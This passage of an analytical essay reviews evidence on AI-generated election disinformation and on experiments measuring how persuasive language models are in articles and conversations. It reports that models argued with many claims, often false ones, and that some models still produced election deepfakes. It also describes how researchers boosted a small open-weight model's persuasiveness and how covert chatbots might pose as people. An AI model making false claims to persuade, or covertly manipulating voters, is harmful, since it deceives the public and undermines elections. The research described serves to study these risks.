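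The midterms also show why polls are a poor way to detect AI's influence. Simon and Altay suggested that mass persuasion by AI might have shown up in 2024 as a gap between polls and results. There was such a gap in 2026, but it favoured the Democrats, even though Republican-affiliated groups had run nearly all the AI ads. Polls go wrong for many reasons, so a gap favouring the Republicans would have been just as hard to interpret.

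Rumours of electoral fraud followed an older pattern. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, published three weeks after the election, describes thousands of accounts that presented real power cuts and machine errors as sabotage. As results came in, many of the same accounts called the totals statistically implausible. The rumours lost much of their force after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and they did not revive on a large scale when he later posted doubts about the vote. Neither the outages nor the president's remarks required AI, which fits the critics' view that politicians influence misinformation more than the tools for making it do.

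Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported a different worry, that voters would stop believing genuine material. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real recordings of themselves as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023 that this tactic does not depend on AI, giving the example of Donald Trump questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape. They are right, but the tactic may work better when everyone has seen convincing fakes. Counts of deepfakes would miss that effect because the disputed recordings are real.

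Chatbots were not much help to a voter checking a suspicious clip. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). However, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

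These early assessments mostly cover ads, rumours and chatbots. They contain much less about covert operations, the subject Sedova and her co-authors wrote about. OpenAI took more than a year to expose one such operation, Bogus Bylines.

### The early warning system

In December 2021 Sedova and her co-authors urged governments and companies to build an early warning system for disinformation campaigns. The US government has since moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, the kind of work Sedova had done there. An early warning system would also depend on cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry. Before the midterms, sources described that cooperation as weakening, according to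 DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

The retreat makes it slightly easier to test the team's forecast that AI-powered campaigns might not be very disruptive if societies acted. The United States weakened some of its defences, and the midterms still passed without obvious AI disruption, which is modest evidence that the threat was small to begin with. The evidence is weaker because the closed offices had helped look for foreign operations, and because AI companies continued to ban the operators they found.

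The critics have reason to worry about the retreat too. Simon, Altay and Mercier credited journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, and they wanted to strengthen those institutions. Since then, Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, The Express Tribune reported, and no federal rule limits the use of AI in political messages.

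So far the critics' expectation has held up, even though some of the protection it depended on is gone. But they cite as evidence Meta's figure of less than 1%, which came from the work of professional fact-checkers. Where Meta no longer uses them, it will be harder to find out whether the figure has changed.

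## Experiments on whether machine-written propaganda persuades

An experiment can show whether a single message changed anyone's mind, which an election result cannot. Researchers randomly choose who reads the message, then compare the readers' opinions with those of people who never saw it. Two of the changes that Sedova and her co-authors predicted in 2023 can be tested this way: more persuasive messages, and chatbots that try to persuade their targets one at a time.

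### GPT-3 and real propaganda

In the first test, part of the May 2021 study, Sedova's team surveyed Americans on whether the US should withdraw its remaining troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short arguments on both sides, and the researchers chose which ones to show. *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a conference talk on the work, gives examples, including a message that called sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder for China to cooperate on climate change.

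After respondents read five such messages, the share opposed to sanctions doubled, according to CSET. The messages on Afghanistan changed some answers too. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reported that a sample of 1,171 people found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine (2021), which covered the talk, reported about 1,700 participants.

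The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting percentage, because it could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 30% to 60%. The researchers also picked the messages, so the survey tested the combined work of people and GPT-3, not GPT-3's average output. Respondents read five messages in a row, which few people would do while scrolling through social media. A change in their answers does not show that GPT-3 persuaded them better than a human propagandist would have.

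Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. Sedova was not among the authors. The researchers took six short articles that investigators had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, then had it write three versions.

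In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. Their answers on the other four topics, which they had not read about, served as the baseline.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
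| GPT-3 articles from prompts rewritten in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from rewritten prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 on its own did slightly worse than the propagandists. With either kind of human help, the difference was not statistically significant. The last row overstates how well the model would do in practice, because the researchers used the survey's own results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would do best, and some of those picked probably scored well by luck.

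The increase of about 20 points over the baseline also calls for some caution. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Few Americans would have had firm views about that, and respondents gave their opinion immediately after reading the article.

This result comes from an old model, tested almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda that was at least as persuasive. But the human-written articles used for comparison were not strong, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and barely half thought them well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both measures, which fits the forecast that models would help propagandists who write in a foreign language.

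For articles, then, the evidence, including the DCWeekly survey, supports the forecast about cost better than the forecast about persuasion.

### Chatbots that argue

A conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a single article does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well models persuade in conversation, using three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models under instructions to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

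In the average condition, opinions moved by 9.4 points, which are steps on the opinion scale and not the percentage of people who changed sides. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people about 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

Packing the conversation with facts and evidence was the most successful of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values had less effect. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more. Musser had suggested something similar in 2021, when he said GPT-3's arguments might not need to be very good if an operator could produce many of them.

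When models made more claims, they often made more false ones. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate when it argued from information, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, so a propagandist with a strong case has little reason to invent facts, while a model arguing a weak case may invent them without being told to.

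Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation. The researchers tried giving the models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some tests trained the models on data that also covered age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier, who had doubted that tailoring would be worth its cost. It doesn't rule out that responding to people helps, because even a chatbot with no advance information could read and answer what its partner wrote.

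*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the British results. Hackenburg's team had almost 77,000 participants, so they could more easily detect a gain of three or four points, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that conversation always gives the same advantage.

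The researchers' work on small models matters more for covert operations, because an operator could run a small open-weight model unobserved. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, one such open-weight model, from about six points to nine, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

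Building such a system would be hard, because the researchers trained the predictor on more than 56,000 conversations and had measured people's opinions before and after each one. In later work they withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

### Candidates and champion debaters

A second large study measured voting intentions, which are closer to votes than political opinions are. Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate shifted slightly further toward that candidate, and those who opposed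 the candidate shifted more. The results in Canada and Poland were similar.

Factual claims about policy again persuaded people more than talk of personality, and some of those claims were again wrong. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right, although they had been told to stick to the facts. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, whereas a covert operator would hide that intent.

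In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. They also used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared them with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

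The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, and the models by about 13.9. Debaters who then practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions reached 9.7 points, though that improvement could be due to chance. The models' figure is higher than those from 2025, but the two studies covered different issues and used different prompts, so the difference isn't good evidence of a year's progress.

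The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the models write at the debaters' length and pace, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their advantage over the practised debaters disappeared.

A chatbot posing as a person would have to write more slowly, since no one can type 300 words in a second. Participants rated the slowed-down models as more human-like. At that pace a chatbot would lose much of its persuasive advantage, but it would still argue about as well as a champion debater and could do so with thousands of people at once.

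An operator's messages may lose little persuasive power when readers are told that a machine wrote them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a test of labels on written messages. Perceived partisanship may matter more. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and did worse when they thought it was politically biased. False claims hardly seem to arouse suspicion. In the 2026 contest, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

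### How long it lasts and who would listen

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Any lasting effect from a conversation of about 14 minutes is remarkable, but a propagandist trying to influence an election would have to hold the conversation close to the vote or keep repeating it. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect.

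They also tested behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a small bonus is also a much easier decision than changing a vote.

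The larger difficulty is getting people to have the conversation at all. The participants had signed up for a study that paid about £12 an hour. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so they evidently didn't mind arguing with a machine. But they had already set aside the time, and no rival persuader was competing for their attention.

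Suppose an operator's chatbots write to 100,000 people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation. An effect of 12.9 points on those 1,000 people is an average of 0.13 points across everyone contacted. Once the effect fades to 1.9 points, the average is 0.02. Doubling the chatbots' persuasiveness would raise this average as much as doubling the share who stay to 2%, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content generally varies far more than its persuasiveness does. Operators also need many accounts to post at scale. Lohn and Musser estimated in 2021 that producing 1% of some 850 million daily posts would take about 350,000 accounts.

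This arithmetic supports the critics' argument when the target is a national electorate, but an operator with only a few hundred targets could spend weeks finding a way into each conversation.

The forecast that chatbots would become a new tactic looks less speculative than Simon, Altay and Mercier thought. The experiments show that a chatbot can change a stranger's opinion in 15 minutes, though they did not test longer relationships. Political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, so the results cannot show how many people would answer a covert chatbot's first message.
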